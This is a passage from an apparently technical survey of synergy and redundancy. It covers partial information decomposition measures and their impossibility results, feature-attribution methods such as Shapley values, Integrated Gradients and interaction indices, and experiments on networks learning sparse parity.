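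| AND | 0.19 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Number of heads in two tosses | 0.50 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Two independent bits | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Red and green sensors | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Two instruments, each right nine times in ten | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

The choice of measure can even reverse a comparison. AND has more synergy than two independent bits under BROJA and less under MMI.

### What redundancy should mean

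These formulas reflect different ideas of what it means for two features to supply "the same" information. Williams and Beer's measure and MMI compare amounts of information. Harder and colleagues objected that two features can supply equal amounts of information with different content, as two independent bits do. They proposed the *identity property*, which requires redundancy to equal I(X₁;X₂) when the target is the pair (X₁,X₂). BROJA has this property, but the other two measures do not.

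BROJA compares features by how well someone who sees each one could bet on the target. In an AND gate, seeing either input allows equally good bets on the output, so BROJA gives neither input any unique information. It counts the information that each input carries alone as redundant, even though the inputs are independent. Redundancy that comes from the rule that produces the target, rather than from correlation between the features, is called *mechanistic redundancy*.

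Liardi and colleagues report that some critics think BROJA overstates redundancy by introducing correlations that the features do not have. Suppose a one-bit message goes to one of two people at random, and the other person receives a blank letter. Each letter supplies half a bit on average, but the two never supply information at the same time. Each letter would have the same joint distribution with the message if both people received the message half the time and both received a blank otherwise. BROJA therefore gives half a bit of redundancy and half a bit of synergy, although a reader might expect only unique information.

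Those who think independent features cannot be redundant can choose the lower end of the range, which gives 0.189 bits for AND and no synergy for the letters. Van Santen and colleagues show that this choice matches an information-theoretic version of Hi-Fi, a method for measuring feature importance. Awkwardly, the lower end also gives each of the two instruments 0.21 bits of unique information, even though they are equally accurate and so equally useful for any decision.

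Another group of measures allows negative parts. Matthias, Makkeh and colleagues explain one of these in *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition* (2025). It treats redundancy as knowledge that two observers share. Suppose both inputs to XOR are 0, and each observer sees one of them. Both observers then know that at least one input is 0. This leaves three equally likely input pairs, only one of which gives the actual output, 0. The shared knowledge is misleading because it lowers the probability of the correct output from ½ to ⅓. The same happens with the other input pairs, so the redundancy is −0.585 bits. The synergy of XOR is then only 0.415 bits, so even the standard example has a full bit of synergy only if the parts cannot be negative.

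### The lattice for three or more features

With three features, each term of the decomposition must specify which groups of features provide a piece of information. Williams and Beer label a term by the smallest sufficient groups. For example, {1}{23} stands for information available from X₁ alone, or from X₂ and X₃ together, but not from X₂ or X₃ alone. No group in a label contains another, since the larger one would be superfluous. Three features have eight kinds of label, ignoring how the features are numbered.

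| Example of label | Where the information is available | Number of terms |
|---|---|---|
| {1}{2}{3} | Any single feature | 1 |
| {1}{2} | Either of two features | 3 |
| {1}{23} | One feature, or the other two together | 3 |
| {1} | One feature only | 3 |
| {12}{13}{23} | Any pair | 1 |
| {12}{13} | Either of two pairs | 3 |
| {12} | One pair only | 3 |
| {123} | All three together | 1 |

The labels form a *lattice*, a partial order in which information that is easier to obtain lies lower. One label lies below another if every group in the upper label contains a group from the lower one. The redundancy of a collection of groups is the sum of all terms at or below its label. One can therefore compute the terms by subtraction, starting from the bottom term, which is the redundancy of all three features. For example, the term {1}{2} is the redundancy between X₁ and X₂ minus the bottom term.

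As features are added, the number of terms grows much faster than the number of equations. Shannon's formulas give 2ⁿ − 1 equations for n features. With two features, one value is free. With three, there are 7 equations for 18 terms, so 11 values are free. Five features leave 7,548 values free, and six leave more than 7.8 million. Williams and Beer's measure and MMI determine all these values for any number of features by taking the minimum over groups instead of single features. BROJA gives a full decomposition only for two features.

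### Requirements that conflict

A better definition cannot settle every disagreement, because some attractive requirements contradict each other. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are independent fair bits, X₃ is their XOR, and the target lists all three. The target has only 2 bits of entropy because any two entries determine the third. Now impose three requirements:

- No term is negative.
- Renaming the values of the target does not change the terms.
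- Two independent features have no redundancy about a target that is simply the pair of them.

X₁ and X₂ are independent, and the target is equivalent to the pair (X₁,X₂), so X₁ and X₂ have no redundant information about it. The same reasoning applies to the other two pairs. But each feature supplies 1 bit, and if no two features share any of it, the three together must supply at least 3 bits, when in fact they supply only 2.

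Rauh and colleagues found this contradiction in 2014. Matthias and colleagues prove that it arises for three or more features, and that dropping any one of the three requirements removes it. For instance, if negative terms are allowed, the sums balance when {1}{23}, {2}{13} and {3}{12} are 1 bit each and {12}{13}{23} is −1 bit, but the user then has to explain what a negative amount of information means.

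Lyu, Clark and Raviv (2025), in *The Whole Is Less than the Sum of Parts*, blame the rule that the terms must add up to the total. In the same example, each entry of the target is available from one feature or from the other two together. This gives three terms of 1 bit each, which add up to more than the target's 2 bits. When the target consists of the three features themselves, these terms are always equal, and Lyu and colleagues make the sum correct by leaving one out. Liardi and colleagues point out that a closely related proof by the same group also requires non-negative terms, an assumption it does not list.

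Matthias and colleagues prove that another conflict arises with only two features. Mutual information obeys the chain rule, but redundancy about a target with two components cannot if no part is negative and the order of the components does not matter. Let X₁ and X₂ be independent fair bits, let Z be their XOR, and let the target be the pair of X₁ and Z.

1. Take X₁ first. X₂ gives no information about X₁, so there is no redundancy about it. Once X₁ is known, the feature X₁ has nothing to add about Z, so there is no redundancy there either. The total is 0 bits.
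2. Take Z first. Neither feature alone gives information about Z, so there is no redundancy about it. Once Z is known, each feature determines X₁, so they share 1 bit. The total is 1 bit.

Lyu, Clark and Raviv (2026), in *Structural Impossibility of Antichain-Lattice Partial Information Decomposition*, argue that the lattice is inadequate whatever axioms one adopts. They construct two systems, each with three features of three bits. In both, the target has three binary entries, and each entry can be recovered from a different single feature or from the other two together. The terms {1}{23}, {2}{13} and {3}{12} are therefore 1 bit each in both systems. But the entries are independent in the first system, while in the second the third entry is the XOR of the other two, so the features provide 3 bits about the target in the first and 2 in the second. No formula can therefore recover the total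 from the terms.

The proof makes the natural assumption that the terms can be read from each entry of the target separately. Under MMI, the two systems have different terms, which add up correctly to 3 and 2 bits. The result therefore allows a consistent decomposition, but it shows that the terms cannot both add up to the total and keep the meaning their labels suggest.

### Choosing a measure for a purpose

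Matthias and colleagues reject the conclusion that researchers should abandon PID. They argue that there can be several legitimate notions of redundancy, and that not all of the conflicting requirements are essential. They also cite the success of networks that learn by optimizing parts of the decomposition. That success shows that the quantities can be useful as training objectives, but not that any of them is the true amount of synergy.

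The question can guide the choice of measure. BROJA suits questions about decisions, such as whether a second sensor offers anything that the first does not. The lower end of the range suits a claim that synergy exists, because synergy found at that end is also present under every other non-negative measure. MMI gives an upper bound on synergy, but it is a poor choice for showing that a feature has no unique information, because it always assigns none to the weaker feature.

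Van Santen and colleagues show in simulations how much the choice of measure matters. They generated binary targets from a logistic model with two binary features and no interaction term. Under MMI, synergy exceeded 1% of the joint information in 86% of cases, and in 46% of cases it did so although there was no net synergy. Across all the simulations, another non-negative measure could set 68% of the synergy under MMI to zero.

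### Estimating synergy from data

All these calculations assume that the probabilities are known. The simplest estimate uses the frequencies observed in a sample, but chance patterns in a finite sample look like dependence. For two variables with K and L possible values and N observations, they add about (K − 1)(L − 1)/(2N ln 2) bits to the estimated mutual information. A pair of features has more possible values than either feature alone, so the error in the joint information is larger than the two single-feature errors combined. If the features and the target each have L values, the difference is

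(L² − 1)(L − 1) − 2(L − 1)² = (L − 1)³,

divided by 2N ln 2. Small samples therefore make data look more synergistic than they are. With 10,000 observations, the error in net synergy is less than 0.0001 bits for binary variables but about 0.05 bits for variables with ten values. With 1,000 observations and ten values, the formula gives half a bit, although it is unreliable when there is only one observation for each possible combination. Shuffling the target values breaks their link with the features, so the net synergy that remains gives an idea of the error.

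Measuring synergy between continuous features often requires choosing how many *bins*, or ranges of values, to divide them into. Using fewer bins reduces sampling error but discards detail. Suppose two features are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and the target is whether the first is larger. The net synergy is 0.44 bits. Splitting each feature into two equal bins lowers it to 0.12 bits, and using four bins gives 0.25 bits. The result approaches the true value as the number of bins grows.

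Van Santen and colleagues offer a significance test for one component of synergy. They fit the most random distribution that matches the three two-variable tables, then measure how much of the dependence in the data it misses. This missing part, which requires a three-way dependence, accounts for all of the synergy in XOR and none in AND. Almost all of the sampling error also falls in this part, so a test is needed to tell whether an estimate above zero reflects more than sampling error. In simulations with 2,000 observations, a standard likelihood-ratio test kept to its stated rate of false positives and reliably detected three-way dependence of 0.01 bits or more.

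Gaussian formulas avoid binning because they need only correlations. If the features have correlations r₁ and r₂ with the target and r₁₂ with each other, then

net synergy = ½ log₂ [(1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²)(1 − r₁₂²)/D],

where D = 1 − r₁² − r₂² − r₁₂² + 2r₁r₂r₁₂. Barrett proved that Williams and Beer's measure and MMI coincide for Gaussian variables with a single target, and BROJA coincides with them too. This agreement does not make the answer unique. For two uncorrelated features that each have a correlation of 0.6 with the target, all three give 0.60 bits of synergy, while the lower end of the range is 0.27. The formula also misses any synergy that leaves no trace in the correlations. In XOR data every correlation is zero, so the formula gives no synergy where there is 1 bit.

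### O-information

Researchers who study many variables often avoid the lattice by using O-information, which needs no definition of redundancy. It is the difference between two measures of overall dependence:

Ω = TC − DTC.

TC is the total correlation. DTC, the *dual total correlation*, is the joint entropy minus the summed uncertainty that remains about each variable when all the others are known. If n variables are copies of one fair bit, TC is n − 1 and DTC is 1, so Ω = TC − DTC is n − 2. If they are instead random bits constrained only to have a fixed parity, the values of TC and DTC swap, so Ω is −(n − 2).

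O-information requires only 2n + 1 entropies, or 17 for eight variables, but it measures only the balance between redundancy and synergy. Suppose each of four variables contains a copy of the same fair bit and one digit of a random four-bit string with even parity. Total correlation and dual total correlation are both 4 bits, so their difference, the O-information, is zero, as it would be for four independent coins. O-information can therefore be near zero even when redundancy and synergy are both large. It also has no designated target, so a negative value for a set of features and a label indicates that synergy dominates, but not that the synergy is about the label.

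### What to ask of a reported amount

A reader first needs to know whether a synergy figure is a net synergy, an O-information or one part of a decomposition, and if it is part of a decomposition, which redundancy measure was used. This also applies to synergy measured inside trained networks and in datasets that combine text, images and sound. For two features, a study should also report the mutual information between the target and each feature, and between the target and both features together. A reader can then calculate the range of possible synergy values and check whether the conclusion holds at both ends.

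Measures can agree simply because they satisfy the same equations. Van Santen and colleagues discuss a study of psychiatric symptom networks that found consistent patterns across five measures. All measures that satisfy the three equations give the same net synergy, so they must agree on whether synergy or redundancy is larger. Agreement on which pairs have the most synergy is more informative, because the equations don't guarantee it.

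Interpreting an estimate of synergy requires knowing how many values each variable has, how many observations there are, and how much synergy the same procedure finds in shuffled data. An estimate of 0.05 bits means little if shuffled data give 0.04. With more than two features, the study should state whether "synergy" includes all information that no single feature supplies or only information that requires the whole group.

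## What proofs say about scoring features one at a time

Feature attribution computes its scores from a model's outputs rather than from mutual information, so it doesn't need a definition of redundancy. But several theorems limit what a reader can infer from those scores.

### Shapley values

The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 as a way of dividing a group's earnings among its members. In machine learning the features are the members, and the earnings are the model's prediction for one input. The method needs a *value function*, v(S), which is the model's output when only the features in the set S are present. Absent features usually take their values from a baseline. With d features, the score of feature i is

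φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over all sets S that do not contain i. The second bracket is the change in output when feature i joins S. The first is the probability that exactly the members of S come before i in a random order, so the score is the average change over all orders.

The XOR function outputs 0 at the input (1,1). If absent features are set to 0, adding feature 1 first raises the output from 0 to 1, while adding it second lowers the output from 1 to 0. The average of +1 and −1 is 0, and the same is true of feature 2, so both features score 0.

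The scores change if absent features are fair coin flips and v averages over them. The output is then ½ with no features present and still ½ with one, and it drops to 0 when the second joins. Each feature contributes 0 if it joins first and −½ if it joins second, so each gets −0.25. (The scores of ½ and ½ given earlier for XOR divided one bit of mutual information, an average over all inputs. Here the method divides a single prediction.)

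A model with no interaction can get the same scores. Compare XOR with the additive function g = 1 − (x₁ + x₂)/2.

| Input | XOR | g |
|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0 | 1 |
| (0,1) | 1 | ½ |
| (1,0) | 1 | ½ |
| (1,1) | 0 | 0 |

XOR and g both average ½ over the four inputs and output 0 at (1,1). Each feature also scores −0.25 there for both functions. But changing both inputs to 0 leaves the output of XOR at 0 and raises the output of g to 1. With the all-zero baseline, a model that always outputs 0 gets the same scores as XOR at (1,1). The scores at this input therefore cannot show whether the features interact.

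### Integrated Gradients and the baseline

Integrated Gradients is a widely used alternative for models with slopes, such as neural networks. It moves in a straight line from a baseline input x′ to the actual input x and adds up the slope of the output with respect to each feature along the way:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα.

Like Shapley values, these scores add up to the difference between the prediction and the baseline output.

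*Explaining Explanations* (Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee, 2020) applied integrated gradients to a neural network that computes XOR, with (0,0) as the baseline. The inputs (0,0) and (1,1) got identical scores. The formula x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂, a smooth version of XOR, shows why. On the way from (0,0) to (1,1), the slope with respect to each feature falls steadily from +1 to −1, so the positive and negative halves cancel and both features score zero. They also score zero at (0,0), because that input is the baseline.

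Feature scores can depend on the choice of baseline, even for a simple product. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) take f = x₁x₂ at (1,1), where the output is 1. With the baseline (0,0), Integrated Gradients gives each feature ½. With the baseline (1,0), only the second feature changes, and the scores are 0 and 1. Sarpong and Commey regard both results as valid answers to different questions, because each compares the prediction with a different baseline.

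Shapley values and Integrated Gradients can disagree even when they use the same baseline. *Distributing Synergy Functions* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives the example of x₁¹⁰⁰x₂ at (2,2), with a zero baseline. Shapley values give each feature half of the output, because the output is zero unless both features are present. Integrated Gradients gives 100/101 of the output to x₁ and 1/101 to x₂, in proportion to their exponents.

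When features depend on each other, the analyst must also decide whether an absent feature should vary freely or stay consistent with the features that are present. Sivill and Flach (2023), in *Shapley Sets*, consider the model X₁ + X₃ with a third feature, X₂, that always equals X₃. Suppose that X₁ and X₃ are independent fair bits and that all three features are 1. If absent features vary freely, the Shapley values are ½ for X₁, 0 for X₂ and ½ for X₃. If they stay consistent, X₂ and X₃ get ¼ each, even though the model never uses X₂, because knowing either feature reveals the other.

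### An impossibility theorem

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that a large family of attribution methods cannot reliably predict what would happen if a feature changed. People often read attribution scores as such predictions. In *algorithmic recourse*, for example, a rejected loan applicant may want to know whether a higher income would help. A hospital may want to know whether an X-ray classifier responds to a *spurious feature*, such as a watermark.

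The family includes every method with two properties.

- A method is *complete* if the scores always add up to f(x) − E[f(X)], where X follows the baseline distribution.
- A method is *linear* if, whenever the model is a sum of one-feature functions f₁(x₁) + … + f_d(x_d), feature j gets the same score as it would if fⱼ were the whole model.

Integrated Gradients has both properties, and so does SHAP when absent features vary freely.

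The theorem also makes two assumptions. The user asks about changes to feature j within some window around its current value. First, the baseline must have some probability of falling outside that window. Second, for any behaviour the user has in mind inside the window, the set of possible models must include models that behave that way there and continue outside it as any continuous function made of two linear pieces. Bilodeau and colleagues note that neural networks of reasonable size satisfy this second condition.

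Now suppose the user wants to decide between two behaviours, such as an output that rises with feature j and one that falls. The user applies some rule to the scores, possibly with a random element. *Specificity* is the rule's worst-case probability of being right when the first behaviour is true, and *sensitivity* is the same for the second. The theorem states that

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1.

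A coin flip that ignores the scores already achieves a total of 1.

One feature is enough to show how the proof works. Suppose the baseline is 0 and the input is 1. Model A outputs x. Model B's output rises in a straight line from 0 at x = 0 to 1.25 at x = 0.75, then falls in a straight line to 1 at x = 1. Both models' outputs go from 0 to 1 between the baseline and the input, so any complete method gives the feature a score of 1 in both. But increasing the feature slightly from 1 raises A's output and lowers B's.

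The general proof builds such a pair of models for any two behaviours and any desired score. It fixes what each model does inside the window, makes the model depend only on feature j, and then adjusts its output outside the window until the baseline average gives the desired score. Linearity and completeness give every other feature a score of zero, so the two models have identical scores and no rule based on the scores can distinguish them.

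Models A and B have only one feature, so they involve neither interaction nor synergy. The theorem is about rich model classes and scores that depend on a distant baseline. Synergy is one reason scores can mislead, but the theorem holds without it. The theorem also doesn't apply to every method that gives one number per feature. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the plain gradient at the input, which uses no baseline, always detects whether the output is sensitive to small enough changes in a feature.

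Bilodeau and colleagues warn against taking a Shapley value close to zero to mean that a feature has no effect. They cite a 2021 study of eligibility criteria for cancer trials, which interpreted such values to mean that a criterion had no effect on survival. XOR illustrates the mistake. At (1,1) with a zero baseline, both inputs have Shapley values of exactly zero, yet changing either input alone flips the output.

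### Tests on trained networks

The theorem describes the worst case, so it doesn't show how often training produces models like A and B. Bilodeau and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence that the problem is not rare. One is a calculation for the simple models axⁿ − x, where a is drawn from a standard normal distribution. At x = 1, with a baseline for which the average of Xⁿ is between ½ and 1, any complete and linear method gives a score with the opposite sign to the slope for 25% to 50% of the models.

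The other is an experiment on eight standard datasets. Five are tables (wine origin, credit approval, chess outcomes, protein location and the age of abalone), and three are image collections (MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10). The researchers trained ten networks on each dataset and computed scores for 20 test examples. To find the true answers, they changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in either direction and recorded the output. For recourse, they checked whether raising the feature increased the output more than lowering it. For spurious features, they checked whether the output varied more than it did for 80% of a comparison set.

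SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all cases. The gradient, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input) and LIME (which fits a linear model around the input) use only the model's behaviour near the input, and they did much better on some tabular datasets. On images, no method did much better than guessing.

The image result is less surprising given that the test involves only a small change to a single pixel. Both tasks concern small changes, whereas SHAP and Integrated Gradients compare the input with a baseline that may be far from it. The experiment shows that their scores are a poor guide to local changes in ordinary trained networks, but it does not test how well they describe the difference from the baseline.

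### Querying the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then running the model on changed inputs. To check whether the output responds to a feature, a user can try n random values in the window and look for a change larger than ε. If the output never changes faster than L per unit and the window has width δ, this test has a specificity of 1 and a sensitivity of

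1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ.

With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five queries give a sensitivity of 92%.

Synergy increases the number of queries this remedy needs. A user who changes one input at a time will learn that XOR's output depends on each, but must change both together to learn that the effects cancel. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that checking ten features jointly, such as the pixels of a watermark, takes roughly 20,000 queries for a sensitivity above 90%. The number of queries grows exponentially with the number of features.

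### Lower bounds for models that add up single features

Some networks have a built-in explanation because they compute their output as a sum of contributions, one for each feature. *Sum-of-Parts* (You, Qu and colleagues, 2025) examines how well such contributions can describe a function with interactions. For each set of features S, it takes the absolute difference between how much the true output falls when every feature in S is set to zero and the sum of the contributions in S. The *deletion error* is the total of these differences over all possible sets.

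For the product x₁x₂ at (1,1), deleting either feature or both lowers the output by 1. To match all three drops, the features' contributions α₁ and α₂ would need to satisfy α₁ = 1, α₂ = 1 and α₁ + α₂ = 1, which is impossible. The smallest possible total error is 1.

You et al. computed the minimum total for products of up to 20 features and conjectured that it grows exponentially. A short calculation confirms this. By symmetry, equal contributions are among the best choices, and for an even number of features d the minimum total is the binomial coefficient C(d, d/2) minus 1, which is 251 for ten features and 184,755 for twenty.

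These totals are less bad than they sound, because the number of sets also grows exponentially. Ten features have 1,024 sets and twenty have 1,048,576, so the average error per set falls from 0.25 to 0.18, which is still sizeable for an output that is always 0 or 1.

The *insertion error* starts from an all-zero input and adds features instead. For a single product, contributions of zero are right for every set except the full one, so the total error is at most 1. You et al. therefore use the sum of two products, each covering two thirds of the features, with one third shared. They again conjecture that the total error grows exponentially. But with 18 features, setting all contributions to zero gives a total error of only 128 over 262,144 sets, because the function is zero for nearly all of them. A small insertion error therefore does not make an explanation useful, since all-zero contributions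 do not explain the function.

The bounds on these errors follow from the products in the function and don't involve a data distribution. They therefore reflect functional interaction rather than synergy, although You et al. attribute the errors to correlated features.

The same paper proves that scoring features in groups solves the problem. If a polynomial has m terms, at most m groups are enough to bring both errors to zero, as long as each group matches the features in a term. For a single product, one group containing every feature receives the whole output. The theorem doesn't provide a way to find the groups. The Sum-of-Parts system learns them from the prediction labels, using an attention module that puts 20% of the features in each group.

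### Möbius terms

A more systematic way to score groups is to separate the effect of each group from the effects of the smaller groups inside it. The *Möbius term* of a set S, also called its Harsanyi dividend, is

a(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S|−|T|) v(T),

where the sum runs over all subsets T of S, including the empty set and S itself. For two features this gives

a({1}) = v({1}) − v(∅)
a({1,2}) = v({1,2}) − v({1}) − v({2}) + v(∅).

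The value of any set is the sum of the terms of all its subsets, so the terms describe v completely. The table lists the terms for XOR and for the additive function g = 1 − (x₁ + x₂)/2, both at the input (1,1).

| | XOR, zero baseline | XOR, coin-flip baseline | g, coin-flip baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| a(∅) | 0 | ½ | ½ |
| a({1}) and a({2}), each | 1 | 0 | −¼ |
| a({1,2}) | −2 | −½ | 0 |
| Shapley value of each feature | 0 | −¼ | −¼ |

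The economist John Harsanyi showed in 1963 that Shapley values split each Möbius term equally among the features in it. For XOR with a zero baseline, each feature gets its own term of 1 plus half of the −2 pair term, which adds up to 0. With the coin-flip baseline, each feature gets half of the −½ pair term, or −¼. The function g has no pair term, but its single-feature terms are also −¼, so it has the same Shapley values as XOR even though their Möbius terms differ.

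Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove that, if every group of features can have a score, the Möbius terms are the only scores that meet a few modest conditions. For example, the scores must add up to the change from the baseline, and any group containing a feature the model ignores must score zero. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn call these terms synergies, but the terms describe a function and a baseline, not information.

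The drawback is that twenty features have more than a million terms, and for long inputs even estimating the important ones takes special methods. Most researchers therefore limit the size of the groups, but then they must again decide how to divide the larger terms.

### Why the scores of groups are not unique

Part of the appeal of Shapley values is that only one formula satisfies four natural axioms:

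- *Efficiency*: the scores add up to the total change in value.
- *Symmetry*: features that play the same role get the same score.
- *Dummy*: a feature that never changes the value gets zero.
- *Linearity*: the scores for a weighted sum of value functions are the same weighted sum of their scores.

The proof uses *unanimity games*, in which the value is 1 if every feature in a set T is present and 0 otherwise. Any value function is a sum of unanimity games weighted by its Möbius terms, so by linearity it is enough to find the scores for these games. Features outside T get zero by the dummy axiom. Features inside T get equal scores by symmetry, and these sum to 1 by efficiency, so each is 1/|T|.

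Now allow scores for pairs as well as single features, and let T contain three features. The dummy axiom still rules out every group with an outsider, and symmetry requires one score s for each of the three features and one score p for each of the three pairs. Efficiency then gives

3s + 3p = 1.

This is one equation with two unknowns, so the axioms allow any solution, including s = 0 with p = ⅓ and s = ⅓ with p = 0. Researchers have added different requirements to determine s and p.

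The *Shapley interaction index* averages the pair effect v(T ∪ {i,j}) − v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T ∪ {j}) + v(T) over sets T of the other features. T contains the features that come before the pair when i and j are joined into a single player and the players are put in random order. Single features keep their Shapley values, which already add up to the total, so the index violates efficiency unless the interaction scores sum to zero.

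The *Shapley-Taylor index* restores efficiency. When the largest groups scored are pairs, each single feature's score is its effect when no other feature is present. Each pair i, j gets its average pair effect over random orders of all the features, where T is the set of features that precede both i and j. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* derives this formula from an additional axiom, which allows the value of a large unanimity game to go only to groups of the maximum size.

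*Faith-Shap*, which Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, introduced, chooses the scores that best reproduce the value function. It minimizes

Σ μ(S) [v(S) − Σ E(T)]²,

where the inner sum adds the scores E(T) of all permitted groups inside S. The fit must be exact for the empty set and the full set. For other sets the weight μ(S) is proportional to (d − 1)/[C(d,|S|) |S| (d − |S|)]. Tsai and colleagues prove that this is the only index of the best-fitting kind that satisfies all four axioms. If the largest permitted group is a single feature, it gives the ordinary Shapley values.

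For XOR with two features, evaluated at (1,1) with a zero baseline, the Shapley-Taylor index and Faith-Shap both return the Möbius terms, which are 1 for each feature and −2 for the pair. The Shapley interaction index gives 0 to each feature and −2 to the pair. These scores add up to −2, although the output is the same as at the baseline. Janizek and colleagues propose Integrated Hessians, which applies Integrated Gradients twice. For the smooth version of XOR, it gives ½ to each feature and −1 to the pair, so it distinguishes (1,1) from (0,0). Lundstrom and Razaviyayn object that it credits part of a pure pair effect to the individual features.

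With three features, the indices differ more. The table compares two functions at (1,1,1) with a zero baseline. One is the product of the inputs, and the other is the majority function, which is 1 if at least two inputs are 1.

| Index | Product, each feature | Product, each pair | Majority, each feature | Majority, each pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction | ⅓ | ½ | ⅓ | 0 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | ⅓ | 0 | ⅓ |
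| Faith-Shap | −⅙ | ½ | ⅓ | 0 |

In the product, a pair has an effect only if the third feature is already present. That feature comes before the pair in half of all orders when the pair is joined, and in a third when its members are ordered separately, so the scores are ½ and ⅓.

For the majority function, the Shapley-Taylor index attributes the whole output to pairs, while Faith-Shap attributes it all to single features. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* treats a pair score of zero as a defect, because a majority intuitively depends on interaction. Faith-Shap gives pairs a score of zero because its closest fit is a straight line, with a third of a point for each vote. Both sets of scores satisfy the four axioms.

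The table also shows that the XOR problem recurs when pairs of features are scored. The product and the majority function have the same Shapley-Taylor scores, just as XOR and g had the same Shapley values. When two inputs are 1 and the third is 0, the product is 0 and the majority is 1, but the pair scores don't reflect this difference. Scores for groups of up to three features would distinguish the two functions.

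The choice of index can even determine whether an interaction appears to help or hurt. Tsai and colleagues imagine eleven people who each produce nothing alone. A group of two or more produces one unit per person, minus 0.1 for each pair in the group. Faith-Shap gives each pair −0.091, close to the true penalty, while the Shapley interaction index gives 0. The Shapley-Taylor index gives +0.1, because each person's own score is zero and the scores of the 55 pairs must add up to the total output of 5.5 units.

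### The case for single scores

The results above are mainly objections to using single scores to describe how a model behaves. For dividing credit, an equal split can be what the user wants. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn trace the completeness requirement to *cost sharing*, the problem of dividing a bill among people whose demands jointly determine its size. The shares must add up to the bill, and each person needs one number. If two companies supply data that is worth $1,000 together and nothing separately, a contract could reasonably pay each of them $500. Saying that the pair earned $1,000 would be accurate but would not determine each company's payment.

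An example from Sivill and Flach shows how measuring a feature's contribution differs from predicting the effect of changing it. In the model X₁ + 2X₂X₃ at (1,1,1), with a zero baseline, each feature has a Shapley value of 1. Sivill and Flach accept that this makes sense as a measure of how much each feature contributed. But setting either X₂ or X₃ to zero lowers the output by 2, while setting X₁ to zero lowers it by 1. Their own method gives X₂ and X₃ a single joint score of 2. Its limitation is that it would put all the features in one group if each interacted with the rest.

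Shapley values are also the best additive approximation to the value function under Faith-Shap's weights, and the approximation is exact for an additive model. For other models, the size of the error indicates how much the scores miss. At (1,1) with the coin-flip baseline, the scores of −¼ imply that XOR's average output is ¼ when only one feature is present, but it is actually ½. For g, the implied value is correct. Reporting this error along with the scores would distinguish the two functions.

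Comparing a feature's scores across many inputs can also reveal an interaction that its score for one input does not. With the coin-flip baseline, feature 1 of XOR has a score of −¼ at (1,1) and +¼ at (1,0), although its own value is 1 both times. In an additive model with a fixed baseline, a feature's score depends only on its own value, so this variation is evidence of an interaction. In a model with hundreds of features, however, the variation alone would not show which other features were involved.

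## Training experiments on tasks built to need feature combinations

A network can use a combination of features only if it learns that combination during training. To study when this happens, researchers build tasks in which they know exactly how much information each group of inputs carries. In the hardest of these tasks, a learner gains nothing from finding only part of the combination.

### Parity

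In a *sparse parity* task, the input is a string of n random bits and the label is the XOR of k of them. The learner is not given the positions of those k bits. Any k − 1 of them give 0 bits of information about the label and all k give 1 bit, so the information is synergistic even in the strict sense.

If each bit is written as +1 or −1, XOR becomes multiplication, and for k = 3 the label is y = x₁x₂x₃. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, point out that the product of the bits in any wrong subset has zero correlation with the label, even if the subset contains two of the three relevant bits. With n = 50 and k = 3, 20 examples are usually enough to identify the right subset, because there are 19,600 possible subsets and each example rules out about half of the remaining wrong ones. But the task is still hard for a method that learns only from noisy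 averages over the data, because it needs on the order of nᵏ such averages.

*Gradient descent*, the standard way to train a network, is such a method. At each step it changes every weight in the direction that reduces the average error. Barak and colleagues work out the first step for a single neuron that adds up all n inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. The gradient for input i depends on the average of y·xᵢ over the examples with a non-negative sum. This is a product of k − 1 bits if xᵢ is relevant, because xᵢ cancels out, and of k + 1 bits if it is irrelevant. The shorter product has the larger average, which distinguishes the relevant inputs, but the difference shrinks quickly as k grows. For n = 51, the sizes are as follows.

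| Relevant bits (k) | Gradient for a relevant input | Gradient for an irrelevant input | Examples at which sampling error equals the relevant gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.056 | 0.0011 | 160 |
| 4 | 0.0011 | 0.00007 | 380,000 |

Even this faint signal exists only because the neuron responds to all the inputs at once. A neuron connected to only some of the relevant bits would have an average gradient of zero.

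Neural networks can learn parities of a few bits. Barak and colleagues tried fifteen network configurations on inputs of 10, 20 and 30 bits, of which two to four were relevant. Each configuration had a learning rate at which at least 5 of 25 runs reached 100% accuracy within 100,000 steps. Accuracy typically stayed at chance for most of training and then rose abruptly.

The network seems to make steady progress while its accuracy is flat, rather than searching at random until it gets lucky. Its weights moved steadily away from their starting values during that time. A random search would also succeed almost immediately in some runs, but none did in a million runs. A simplified network that multiplies k weighted sums shows how steady progress can produce a sudden jump. Each relevant weight grows at a rate equal to the product of the other k − 1 relevant weights. With k = 3, a weight that starts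 at 0.01 takes 90 units of time to reach 0.1 and only 9 more to reach 1.

Training can plateau even when the network is not stuck in a bad local minimum. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) describes a tree-shaped model that computes the parity of all n inputs. The model has no bad local minima of the usual kind, where every small change increases the error although a better solution exists elsewhere. But from one half-learned state, every path that lowers the error has order at least n/2, which roughly means that a small step of size ε lowers the error by at most about ε^(n/2).

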